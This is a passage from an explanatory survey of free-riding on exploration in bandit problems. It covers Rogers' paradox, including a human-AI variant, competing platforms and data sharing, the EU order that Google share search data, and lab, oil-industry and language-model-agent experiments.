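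A planner can also bring everyone close to the ceiling if there are enough users with independent signals and information can travel between any two of them. Under the planner's rule, each user follows their own signals when these are decisive, and otherwise copies the most popular choice from the last period. Self-interested users would not follow this rule, because each would do better by always following the majority. In equilibrium all users in such a network learn at the same rate, so the ceiling applies to each of them. It is not known whether they ever learn faster than they would alone.

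The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each state has exactly one best action, and it differs from state to state. If two actions were equally good, users could reveal their signals through which one they picked, at no loss.
- Each user's signals are independent from one period to the next, and no pattern of signals rules out a state. If exactly two of three users always had correct signals, their first choices would reveal the state.
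- Users see only choices. If they also see their neighbours' signals, the ceiling in equilibrium rises in proportion to the largest number of people whose signals any one user can see.

The ceiling also applies only to how quickly mistakes disappear in the long run. A large group can still do much better than a lone user early on.

### Rogers' paradox

In a changing world, people also have to keep checking whether old information is still correct. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that the ability to copy others may then bring no average benefit. The paper models an imaginary species, the snerdwump, in which some individuals learn about their environment directly and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

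Suppose each individual gets a payoff of 2 if their behaviour suits the environment and 0 if it doesn't. Learning directly always finds the right behaviour but costs 0.4, so individual learners get 1.6. Copying is free. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment is reshuffled, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. Rogers' formula for the copiers' payoff is then

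1 + (1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)),

where p is the share of copiers and u is the chance of a reshuffle.

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 83% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has recently checked the environment. As copying spreads, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Natural selection favours whichever type does better, so copying spreads until both types do equally well, which happens when 83% of the population are copiers. The average payoff is then 1.6, the same as if nobody could copy. The population would do best with about 55% copiers, but at that point each individual learner would still do better by copying.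 The gain from pooling disappears for the same reason as in the symmetric equilibrium of the two-round game.

*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* finds the same pattern when the arms change over time and each user either always copies others or always searches alone.

In equilibrium, as long as some people learn only on their own, everyone else does exactly as well as they do. Copying can therefore raise the average payoff only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, or if people who combine the two methods replace those who learn only on their own.

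In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) propose critical learning, in which a person copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the example, if everyone does this, the copied behaviour is wrong only 5% of the time, and the average payoff is 2 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.98. This figure assumes that people can recognise a wrong behaviour and lose nothing by trying it. Enquist and colleagues find that critical learning usually beats learning alone, and that other strategies cannot displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly, or copying reduces the payoff much more than learning alone does.

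Where people live can also matter. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated a grid of 6,400 individuals who copied their neighbours. Random copying sometimes raised the average payoff above that of a population without copying, but under other conditions it spread even though it pushed the average below that level. Critical learning often solved these problems, as did learning alone first and copying only after failing. Under some conditions, though, random copying still outcompeted both strategies, and the paradox remained.

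Deffner and McElreath (2022) show in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* that adding age groups does not remove the paradox either. If people with the right behaviour live longer, older people are more likely to have it. The share with the right behaviour can then exceed what individual learners would reach, but the population's average fitness still equals that of individual learners.

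### Learning from an AI that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to this kind of model. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing in each period. People who learn alone find the best behaviour 62.7% of the time, after allowing for the effort involved. People can also copy a random person or consult the AI without effort. After each period, the AI updates to match the whole population's current behaviour.

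In the long run, 58% of people have the right behaviour, the same as without the AI. Making the AI cheaper or more reliable than copying a person does not change this share. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better alone does not change it either, although people then rely on the AI much less.

People do better if they check the AI's answer and learn alone when it is wrong. If the AI is right 58% of the time and learning alone fails 37.3% of the time, someone who does this succeeds 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 84%, of the time. In the simulations, this raised the long-run share of people with the right behaviour, though by less when the world changed quickly. The simulated people always know when an answer is wrong, but real users often do not, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge.

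The basic model also assumes that the AI knows only what people already know, so Collins and colleagues tried an AI that can learn directly from the world, as systems do when they test code or take other actions. When the AI learned easily and accurately, people did much better, even without checking its answers. When it learned easily but often reached wrong conclusions, people did worse unless they checked.

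In another version, each time a person consulted the AI, their ability to learn alone fell by 10%. The population then did worse than without this effect, even though everyone checked the AI's answers. When people could also learn from each other, at a higher penalty, they gradually switched to this and the population did well again.

A follow-up, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), simulates people who can learn from several AI systems. The paradox persists when they choose among these sources without guidance but disappears when the system directs each learner to a suitable source.

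## What happens when a platform explores on its users' behalf?

Most users discussed so far pick their own arms. When a platform picks for its users, those it sends to an uncertain arm may prefer a platform that explores less, so users can free-ride through their choice of platform.

### Two platforms compete for users

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab's model of this, mentioned earlier, has three steps:

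1. Each of two platforms commits to a learning rule.
2. All N users simultaneously choose a platform and stay with it for the whole problem.
3. In every round, each platform picks an arm for each of its users, observes the payoffs and updates its beliefs.

Users want the highest expected discounted payoff, and platforms want as many users as possible. The same two rules can lead to several equilibria among users, so Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a platform judges its rule by the smallest number of users it would have in any of them. Their measure of the outcome, the user quality level, is likewise the lowest payoff that any user gets in any of these equilibria.

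When two platforms compete for a single user, the user always gets the solo optimum, because if neither platform offered the best rule for that user, either could win the user by switching to it. With more users, the outcome depends on who holds the data.

### When each platform keeps its own data

Suppose ten users face the two-round problem on a platform that runs Thompson sampling, where each expects about 1.35. A rival offers a better rule, which picks one of its users at random to try the risky arm in round one. If all ten moved, each would get 1.39 on average. But a user who moved alone would have to be the explorer and would expect only 1.3, so all ten stay with the worse rule.

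In general, users have no reason to leave a platform with rule A as long as R_A(N), the payoff when all N users feed data to it, is at least R(1), the payoff a rival gives its only user. A greedy platform, for example, fails this test because it gives 1.2 however many users it has, and each user would get more alone with a rival that explores.

Users also tend to gather on one platform. Suppose instead that both platforms had users and nobody wanted to move. If platform 1 has n₁ users and platform 2 has n₂, then R₁(n₁) must be at least R₂(n₂ + 1), and R₂(n₂) must be at least R₁(n₁ + 1). If platform 1's payoff strictly rises with each extra user, this gives

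R₂(n₂ + 1) ≤ R₁(n₁) < R₁(n₁ + 1) ≤ R₂(n₂),

so platform 2 would serve its users worse when one more joined. The model rules this out by assuming that every available rule is either strictly information monotonic or information constant.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that every quality level from the solo optimum to the cooperative optimum is an equilibrium. Suppose both platforms run the same rule, which gives each user 1.32 when all ten use the same platform. If one platform improves its rule, all ten users may still stay with the other, because a user who switched alone would get at most 1.3. Platforms count only the users they are sure of, so neither has a reason to improve. Quality can't fall below the solo optimum, because a platform could then guarantee itself a user by offering the best rule for a lone user.

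Which of these equilibria occurs can depend on when platforms enter. If one platform opens first and gets everyone, a newcomer wins users only if its R(1) is above the incumbent's R(N), so the incumbent can keep its users while giving them little more than the solo optimum. In the two-round example, it could run the 1.39 rule and show enough adverts to lower each user's payoff by 0.09. An incumbent that had already learned the risky arm's type from earlier users would offer 1.6 before adverts and could show even more of them.

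The range of possible outcomes is widest for patient users. Jagadeesan and colleagues show this by informally writing the payoff as OPT − √T for a lone user and OPT − √(NT) for N users, where OPT is the payoff from the best arm. Because √(NT) is the regret of the whole group, these expressions don't mean that each user loses more when others join. Each user's share of the regret is √(T/N), which shrinks as the group grows. For users who care only about the first round, there is only one possible outcome, because other people's data cannot help them.

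### When the platforms share data

Now suppose both platforms see everyone's results. This can happen without an agreement, since one search engine can send queries to another and record the answers. A platform can then no longer make up for a bad rule with more data, but sharing may still not guarantee the cooperative optimum.

The cooperative rule, which picks one user at random to explore, loses users to rivals because users can now leave without losing the data. With ten users, each expects 1.39 under this rule. A rival can offer to play safe in round one and then use the shared results. A user who switches to it expects 1.4, since one of the other nine will still explore. But if all ten switched, nobody would explore and each would get only 1.2.

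Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that two platforms with the same rule are in equilibrium exactly when that rule is a symmetric equilibrium of the game in which users explore for themselves. If all users are on one platform and the other offers a different rule, a user who switches gets the same payoff as if they had adopted that rule on their own while everyone else kept the old one. A platform can therefore be sure of winning users only by offering a change that a self-interested user would make anyway. Competition leads the platforms to act in each user's own interest, which is why the group explores too little.

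The earlier results on waiting therefore carry over. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, a platform draws each user's arm independently, so it can't ensure that exactly one user explores. In the two-round example, both platforms send each of the ten users to the risky arm 7% of the time, and each user's expected payoff is 1.3, the solo optimum. With the noisy payoffs from the section on encouragement, users would do better than they would alone but fall short of the cooperative optimum.

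Quality still can't fall below the solo optimum in a symmetric equilibrium. A user could always move to a platform offering the best rule for a lone user, and other users' data would not make that rule worse if the available rules are side information monotonic.

Whether data sharing helps users depends on which equilibrium would have arisen without it. Jagadeesan and colleagues give a case, for users who do not discount, in which sharing leads to a single quality level strictly between the solo and cooperative optima. This level is better than the worst equilibrium with separate data and worse than the best. They conclude that a well-designed way of steering the market towards the best equilibrium would be better for users than data sharing, but they do not say how a regulator could do this.

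### How much depends on the assumptions?

The guarantee of at least the solo optimum is weaker than it sounds. For a search engine, the solo optimum is what it could offer if it learned from only one person's clicks, and almost any real search engine does better than that.

Even this guarantee can fail if users do not coordinate. Suppose three users face two platforms that both run Thompson sampling and keep their data separate. If all three choose the same platform, each has an expected payoff of 1.319. If each tosses a coin to pick a platform, they often split up, and the expected payoff falls to 1.280, below the solo optimum of 1.3. Neither platform gains by improving its rule, because all three users might still choose the other one. Jagadeesan and colleagues exclude this case by considering only equilibria in which users do not randomize.

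Real users can also change platforms at any time. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that this makes no difference when platforms share data, provided that platforms can offer any mixture of the available rules. They leave the case of separate data open. In the two-round example, switching would bring free-riding back even without shared data. A user could spend round one on a platform that plays safe, then move to the one that has explored, and get 1.4, while the exploring platform's own users would average less.

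In the model, all users also have the same preferences. People with unusual tastes gain less from a large platform's data, so they lose less by switching to a small rival. A new platform might survive by serving them, even if it could never attract most users.

Finally, the platforms care only about the number of users. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a platform that values its reputation may offer more than it has to, while one that earns money by recommending advertisers' products may offer less.

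### Competing for one user at a time

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) began a related line of work in which users arrive one after another and each makes a single choice. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) combines that theory with simulations. Two firms competing for market share face the same bandit problem and commit to learning rules. Each new user picks a firm, the firm picks an arm, and only that firm sees the result.

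In the theoretical version, users know the firms' rules but not earlier results, and they pick the firm with the higher expected payoff. If one firm is greedy and the other departs from greedy choice at some point, the greedy firm gets every user from then on. In the two-round example, a firm that tries the risky arm on its first customer offers an expected payoff of 0.5 and a greedy firm offers 0.6, so the customer goes to the greedy firm. The exploring firm gets no data, so it looks just as bad to later customers. In the only equilibrium, both firms are greedy, and nobody finds out whether the risky arm is good.

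This result depends on users reacting to even the smallest difference between firms, so Aridor and colleagues also consider a market in which some users pick a firm at random. The exploring firm then always gets some data. If its rule is sufficiently better, it eventually wins all the users who compare firms.

The better firm may take a long time to pull ahead. Suppose 10% of users choose at random, and a firm's expected regret on its n-th user is 1/√n under the better rule and 1/n^(1/3) under the worse one. The theorem applies once the better rule's regret is less than half the other's, even with one fortieth as many users. Ignoring constants, this takes about four million users, although the better firm could pull ahead much sooner.

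A firm with a better rule can also lose to a rival that copies the rule but makes the greedy choice for some of its users, without learning from them. The rival learns less per user but gives users a better payoff today, so it attracts everyone who compares firms. If 10% of users choose a firm at random, the rival can be greedy 90% of the time and still learn from more users than the original firm. It gets 95% of all users and learns from a tenth of those, which is 9.5% of the market, while the original firm learns from only 5%. As a result, the only possible equilibrium without randomization is for both firms to be greedy. If greedy choice performs badly enough over a long horizon, no equilibrium without randomization exists.

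The simulations use ten arms and 2,000 users, who each pick the firm with the higher average payoff over its last 100 users. Before competition starts, each firm serves some users of its own as a warm-up. The table gives the market share of a firm running Thompson sampling when it competes with a greedy firm.

| How the arms differ | Warm-up of 20 users | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
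| Many very good and very bad arms | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Success rates spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One arm succeeds 70% of the time, the rest 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Exploring early is a disadvantage when some arms are very bad, because users notice the failures and leave. A firm that loses users learns more slowly and falls further behind, which Aridor and colleagues call a "death spiral". This can happen very quickly. In the first row, with a warm-up of 20, all 2,000 users chose the same firm in at least half of the runs. A longer warm-up lets a firm try the worst arms before users can compare firms. In the third row, exploration does little harm because no arm is much worse than the others, and Thompson sampling wins throughout.

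Users who choose at random help only if there are enough of them. When they make up 10% of users in the first row's problem, Thompson sampling's share rises from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000. Without them, it stays at about 30%.

A head start changes a firm's incentives. A firm that serves the first 200 users alone does best with Thompson sampling, because nobody can leave while it explores. In the first row's problem, the newcomer's best response is to be greedy, which gets it only 12% of later users. The newcomer gets 15% if the incumbent keeps only its early data, and 34% if the incumbent keeps only its reputation. Data is therefore a larger barrier than reputation here, although the difference is smaller when the incumbent uses a weaker rule.

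Users as a group do best in this market when one firm has a head start, and they then do almost as well as if one firm ran Thompson sampling for everybody. They do about equally badly when two firms enter together and when there is a monopoly. Adding more greedy firms doesn't help users and can leave them slightly worse off. Aridor and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which firms adopt the best learning rules at moderate levels of competition.

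The monopoly end of the curve, however, depends on the assumption that a monopolist will choose a greedy rule because greedy rules are easier to deploy and its users have nowhere else to go. Aridor and colleagues acknowledge that a monopolist that wanted to serve its users well would choose the best rule and do better than competing firms, because it would have all the data.

Their results are consistent with Jagadeesan and colleagues' finding that competition serves users perfectly when those users care only about the present, because the two analyses count different users' payoffs. A greedy firm gives each one-time user the best payoff available at that moment, but later users lose the benefit of what earlier users might have discovered.

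### Choosing the wrong winner in a test

A company that tests two algorithms on shared data can pick the wrong one, because a greedy algorithm free-rides on the other's exploration. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment on a large recommendation system in which the company showed one group of users more recently published content. The other group's algorithm had not changed, but it was training on the first group's clicks, so its users also began to consume more recent content.

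Li and colleagues find that whether this interference reverses the result of a test depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. If it explores too little, as greedy does, shared data make up for the missing exploration and it appears to win. If it explores too much, the test result is correct, because the excess exploration is built into its rule and other people's data do not remove it.

A company could avoid the problem by separating the two groups' data, but each algorithm would learn more slowly, and the company would have to train and store two sets of models. It could instead run the algorithms at different times, but then a rainy week or a holiday could affect the comparison.

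Li and colleagues propose an easier check. Many companies introduce a new algorithm gradually, for example to 5% of users, then 20%, then 50%. If the algorithm that looks better gets more users, the average result across all users should improve. If the average falls, the apparent winner may have been free-riding. With UCB and greedy, the average must fall at some point, because greedy alone has regret proportional to T.

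The warning could come late, though. Greedy needs only a little exploration from UCB, so the average may keep improving until very few users are left on UCB. A company that stopped at 50% might never see the average fall. The check also compares averages from different periods, so holidays and rainy weeks can also distort it.

### Legal duties to share search data

Regulators have begun to order data sharing. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission issued a binding decision under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Google must give other search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views from January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). AI chatbots with a search function can also qualify for the data (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Rivals will get daily records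 with regional location data for five years, at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

Google has appealed the decision, which it says would make it share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

US federal judges have found that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and in advertising technology, but they declined to break it up. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies are too weak. The search case is still on appeal. In July 2026, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals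 Court*, 2026). In October, Google asked the same court to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides requested a hearing as early as 9 December. They disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google has told the trial court that the government's proposed measures go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

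The theory supports one argument for the European decision. When search engines keep their data separate, a newcomer with a better rule can fail because no single user gains by switching first. Access to the incumbent's data removes that obstacle. But the theory gives no reason to expect that sharing data will produce the best possible search engine. If rivals can use Google's results without exploring themselves, they can offer users a service with fewer experiments, and Google may have to experiment less to keep its users.

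The decision also differs from the model in two ways. First, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that data flow in both directions, while the decision requires Google to share with its rivals but not the reverse, so only the rivals can free-ride. Second, rivals pay for the data, but a price that covers only the cost of supplying the records does not compensate Google's users for the exploration that made the data valuable.

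The theory also doesn't predict how large any of these effects would be. Earlier evidence suggests that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, and that additional data matter most for rare queries. The value of the shared data therefore depends heavily on which queries remain after anonymisation. Rijo reports that Google wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries, and the Commission refused.

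## Do people, firms and AI agents free-ride on exploration in practice?

A user who stops exploring while others continue may be free-riding, but may also dislike risk, undervalue information, or have concluded from the others' results that the arm is bad. A test of free-riding therefore has to compare users who can learn from others with users who face the same choice but cannot. Researchers can set up this comparison in a laboratory, but in real markets they have to find a substitute for it.

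### Pairs with two chances to choose

*Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) reports an experiment much like the two-round example. Fifty-two students played 20 games of two periods each, with changing partners. In each period, a player took either a fixed payment or three draws from an urn, where every red ball paid $5. Nobody knew the share of red balls. If all shares are equally likely, three draws pay $7.50 on average. Both players saw the results of any first-period draws before choosing again. One randomly chosen game paid real money, and players earned $23 on average, including $5 for turning up.

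The most informative players had a safe payment of $8. For them, exploring first loses $0.50 on average, but the results add $1.25 to the expected payoff of the second choice. Half the time their partner had a safe payment of $4 and so had good reason to try the urn anyway, and the rest of the time the partner had $12 and no reason to try it. An $8 player should therefore wait when the partner has $4 and explore when the partner has $12.

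| Own safe payment | Partner's safe payment | Equilibrium choice in period one | Share of choices that were risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Explore | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | Wait | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | Explore | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | Play safe | 2% |

The $8 players explored 25 percentage points less when their partner was going to explore. Nothing else about their own choice differed, so this is good evidence of free-riding. But they also played safe 53% of the time when nobody else would explore, and the most common pattern in that position was never to explore. Too little exploration was therefore a bigger problem than free-riding. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players undervalued information, although a wrong choice here lost only 75 cents on average, which may have been too little to make them think hard. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), attributes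 the shortfall at least partly to errors in decision-making.

Players who had tried the urn in period one were also about 20 percentage points more likely to try it later than players who had not, after allowing for what the draws had shown.

### The exponential game in real time

*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested the exponential-bandit game on 100 students in Sydney, in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was good with probability one half, and a good arm paid 2,500 points about every 100 seconds. Players could switch arms at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average. They played six games and were paid AU$1 per 100 points for one of them.

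In half the groups in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, everyone's risky arm was of the same type. In the other half, each player's arm had its own type, so players could see their partners' results but learn nothing from them about their own arm. Both halves used the same pre-drawn random events, so chance differences in those events don't affect the comparison.

Two people who share an arm receive bad news twice as fast as one, so they should give up sooner even if neither free-rides. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared players at the same beliefs rather than simply comparing time spent exploring. A lone user should stop at a belief of 0.23. Between that belief and about 0.34 for pairs, or 0.36 for groups of three, at least one player waits in any Markov equilibrium. At higher beliefs, exploring is the best choice whatever the others do.

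| | Pairs, shared arm | Pairs, separate arms | Threes, shared arm | Threes, separate arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time exploring, at beliefs where someone should wait | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time exploring, at beliefs where nobody should wait | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms, per player | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

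People explored less when they could use each other's results, and they took turns exploring. Players followed a single cut-off, switching to the safe arm once and staying there, about 80% of the time with separate arms but only about 30% with a shared arm. Eye-tracking data support the idea that players were watching for information. In pairs with a shared arm, 39% of glances at the payoff displays went to the partner's, compared with 14% when the arms were separate.

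However, the second row of the table shows that players with a shared arm also explored less at beliefs where waiting brings no advantage. For pairs, the drop in exploration was larger where theory predicts free-riding, and the difference was statistically significant. For groups of three, the difference was not significant. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have tried to free-ride at the right beliefs but misjudged them, since nobody can update a probability precisely every second. Players who were generally more cautious in groups would produce the same pattern.

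Pairs explored 59% of the time on average, very close to the 60% or 61% that equilibrium predicts given the random events in these games. Their pattern of exploration looked more like the Markov equilibria in which users swap roles than the best equilibrium, in which everyone explores until the belief reaches 0.23 and then stops together.

The players had little reason to find the best arrangement. In pairs, it was worth only about 10 points (10 Australian cents) more per player than taking turns. Even perfect cooperation would have added only about 94 points to a lone user's expected score.

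Players also explored for too long. In the few games where beliefs fell below 0.23, players with a shared arm still explored 33% to 51% of the time, and players with separate arms did so 66% to 76% of the time. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) describes a similar result from a 2020 experiment by Kwon, in which groups kept exploring at more pessimistic beliefs than theory predicts.

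### Teams and imitators

Brütt studied pairs who shared payoffs as well as information, so a breakthrough by either partner paid both. In each of two stages, the partners chose how much effort to put into a project of unknown quality. Theory predicts that partners will put in less effort if they can see each other's. A partner who sees a lot of effort fail becomes pessimistic and does less in the next stage, so each partner does better by holding back at first.

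Participants did the opposite, exploring more when effort was visible and more when they worked on the same project. They understood the logic, since their own beliefs fell after failed effort and they expected their partner's to fall too. Brütt's best explanation is that people led by example and set a norm of high effort. The result may not carry over to users who share only information, such as strangers reading the same reviews, because they lack the reasons to please each other that teammates sharing a prize have.

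Copying can also be useful when it doesn't replace exploration. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 people guessed over 20 rounds whether an urn was mostly red or mostly green. Everyone received a draw in every round whatever they guessed, so nobody could free-ride. In one version, groups of eight saw all of each other's draws. In another, they also saw each other's past guesses and guessed correctly more often, even though those guesses contained no extra information about the urn. People relied on others' guesses mainly when the draws were nearly balanced and hard to read, so they probably benefited from other people's counting.

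People who saw only their own draws and others' guesses did better than people who saw nothing from others, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. This fits the theoretical limit on how fast a group can learn from choices alone.

### Oil companies waiting for the neighbours

An oil company learns about its own tract from the wells its neighbours drill. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company that had not begun exploring within five years lost its lease. An exploratory well cost around $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only about half of the explored leases produced revenue.

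Hendricks and Porter model two neighbours who would each prefer the other to drill first. In the model, each has a roughly 5% chance of drilling per quarter. There is about a 15% chance that neither has drilled by the last quarter, in which case both do. The model therefore predicts that drilling slows and then surges at the deadline, as it did in the Gulf. The table gives the share of still-undrilled leases that companies drilled each year, for groups of leases sold together in the same area.

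| Year of the lease | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 leases in the group | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| More than 20 leases | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Companies never drilled 24% of the leases, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each of these.

Companies might also have delayed drilling to wait for a better oil price, but real prices hardly moved for most of the period. They might have been drilling in an agreed order, but a well takes about three months, so a coordinated group would have finished early. In most groups of more than ten leases, drilling continued into the fifth year. About two thirds of the smaller groups finished before then, so these neighbours may sometimes have coordinated.

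A company short of rigs would also leave its least promising leases until the deadline, so the surge alone is weak evidence of free-riding. As the years passed, companies' decisions depended less on their original bids and more on nearby drilling results. This shows that they learned from their neighbours, but a company that delayed for some other reason would have done so too. There is some evidence that companies delayed less where the leases in an area were unevenly divided. This points more clearly to free-riding, because a company that owns most of an area has few neighbours to wait for.

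Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, points out that companies in the Gulf can be competing for the same oil, which may give neighbours a reason to hurry despite the incentive to wait for information. A race of this kind would hide some free-riding.

The race does not happen in British waters, where neighbours split the profit from a reservoir that crosses their boundary. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses records of North Sea wells from 1964 to 1990. The success rates of neighbouring blocks, about 18 kilometres apart, had a correlation of 0.47, and results from three or more blocks away were almost uninformative. Companies could keep their results confidential for about five years, but news leaked through contractors, shared staff and trades of data. Hodgson estimates that a company saw a rival's result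 64% of the time.

To separate free-riding from other reasons for delay, Hodgson estimated a model of how each company chooses between drilling now and waiting, given what it already knows and where its own and its rivals' licences are. Hodgson then used the model to simulate what companies would have done with different incentives.

- Without the incentive to free-ride, exploration happens about 1.5 years earlier and the industry's total surplus rises by 52%.
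- If companies see all of each other's results but their incentive to wait stays as it was, surplus rises by 24%, because they drill fewer wells in places that a rival already knows to be poor.
- If each company's licences are next to one another, surplus rises by 4%.

A shorter confidentiality period lets companies learn from each other's results sooner, but it also gives them more reason to wait. Immediate publication raises surplus by 28% despite the extra waiting. A period of 7.5 years also raises surplus compared with the actual five years, because companies have less to gain by waiting.

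These gains depend on the model's assumptions, including that companies correctly predict on average how fast their rivals will drill. But a simpler pattern in the data also suggests free-riding, as companies were more likely to explore a block if they operated more of the blocks nearby and so could use the results themselves.

Evidence from other industries is thinner. Hodgson cites a 2018 study by Steck that found significant free-riding among companies learning which mix of inputs works best in hydraulic fracturing. A 2015 study by Covert found that oil companies did not actively experiment with fracking methods even when they were unsure which was best. For farming, Hendricks and Porter mention work by Timothy Besley and Anne Case on the adoption of a new high-yielding cotton. It is harder to tell whether farmers are waiting to learn from others, since a farmer who plants a new crop late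 may be watching the neighbours or may have worse land.

### Language models that can watch each other

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, September 2026) compares AI agents that can learn from each other with agents that work alone. Groups of ten agents played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. All ten ran on the same language model, but each tried to maximize only its own reward. In every round, an agent could look at one other agent's last arm and payoff before choosing its own arm. Both steps drew on a budget of 4,096 tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, and an agent that ran out before choosing got nothing for that round. Other groups faced the same problem but could not see each other's arms or payoffs.

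Jha and colleagues first checked that watching other agents could increase rewards. They gave agents a simple UCB-style rule for deciding whom to watch and which arm to choose. These agents earned about 0.26 more reward per round than agents using UCB alone, on a problem where the best arm's average reward is about 3.8. The language models did not achieve this gain.

| Model | Change in total reward when agents could watch | Change in reward per token |
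|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

With eight runs per model, only GPT-OSS-20B showed a statistically significant fall in reward per token after correction for multiple comparisons. Jha and colleagues found no reliable difference in reward for any model when they compared groups that had used the same number of tokens.

In 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the arm that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than the best one it had found alone. But the group soon settled on these arms and tried far fewer of the 25 than agents working separately did. Qwen's agents spent so long deciding whether and whom to watch that they chose an arm in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when alone.

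Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem. Reserving half the tokens for choosing an arm raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. To force exploration, they blocked watching in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pick an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS-20B's groups used more arms under this rule. Neither change made watching reliably better than working alone under the same rules. For Ministral, forced exploration helped the solo agents about three times as much as those that could watch.

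The groups explored less when they could see each other's results, as free-riders would, but the experiment does not show that the agents held back because they expected others to explore. If too little exploration were the whole problem, forcing it should have helped more. Copying too early explains part of the result for GPT-OSS-20B, and poor use of tokens explains part of it for Qwen. The rest is probably due to agents weighing others' evidence poorly against their own, since the simple rule benefited from the same information.

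A second experiment supports the idea that timing matters. Groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are written instructions for a task, and could copy each other's. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that benefited more, did best when each agent spread four observations over the whole run, which gave the others time to produce files worth copying. Its final accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than when agents made all four observations in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points higher than when agents worked alone.

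With either model, agents that could watch each other freely were not significantly more accurate than solo agents that had spent the same number of tokens. GPT-OSS-120B's agents used a third fewer tokens while learning when they could watch, but by the end all five agents' files typically descended from a single early revision, whereas solo groups kept nearly five separate lines of revisions. A narrower search isn't always harmful, though. In a version of the bandit problem with unlimited arms, GPT-OSS-20B's agents discovered fewer arms when they could watch but still earned more on average.

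These were small groups of fairly small models, all copies of one another, so stronger or more varied agents may do better.

### Why exploration falls short

People, companies and language models all explored less, or later, when they could see others' results, but this did not always leave them worse off. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, pairs with a shared arm earned about 20% more than pairs with separate arms, and groups of three earned about 45% more. In Hodgson's simulations, better information raised surplus even when companies still had an incentive to wait. The language models were the exception, because they could see useful results but did not use them well.

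The other common finding is that users explore too little for reasons unrelated to other users. The oil companies Covert studied avoided experiments, and the $8 players in Boyce and colleagues' study mostly played safe even when their partner was never going to explore. Those players had nobody to wait for, so removing the temptation to wait would not have changed their choices.

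## How can users be brought to explore?

The simplest remedy is to agree on who explores. In the two-round game with a starting belief of 0.5, a public lottery could choose one of ten users. The chosen user complies because they expect 1.3 from exploring and 1.2 from refusing, since nobody else would explore in their place. Before the draw, each user expects 1.39, the cooperative optimum.

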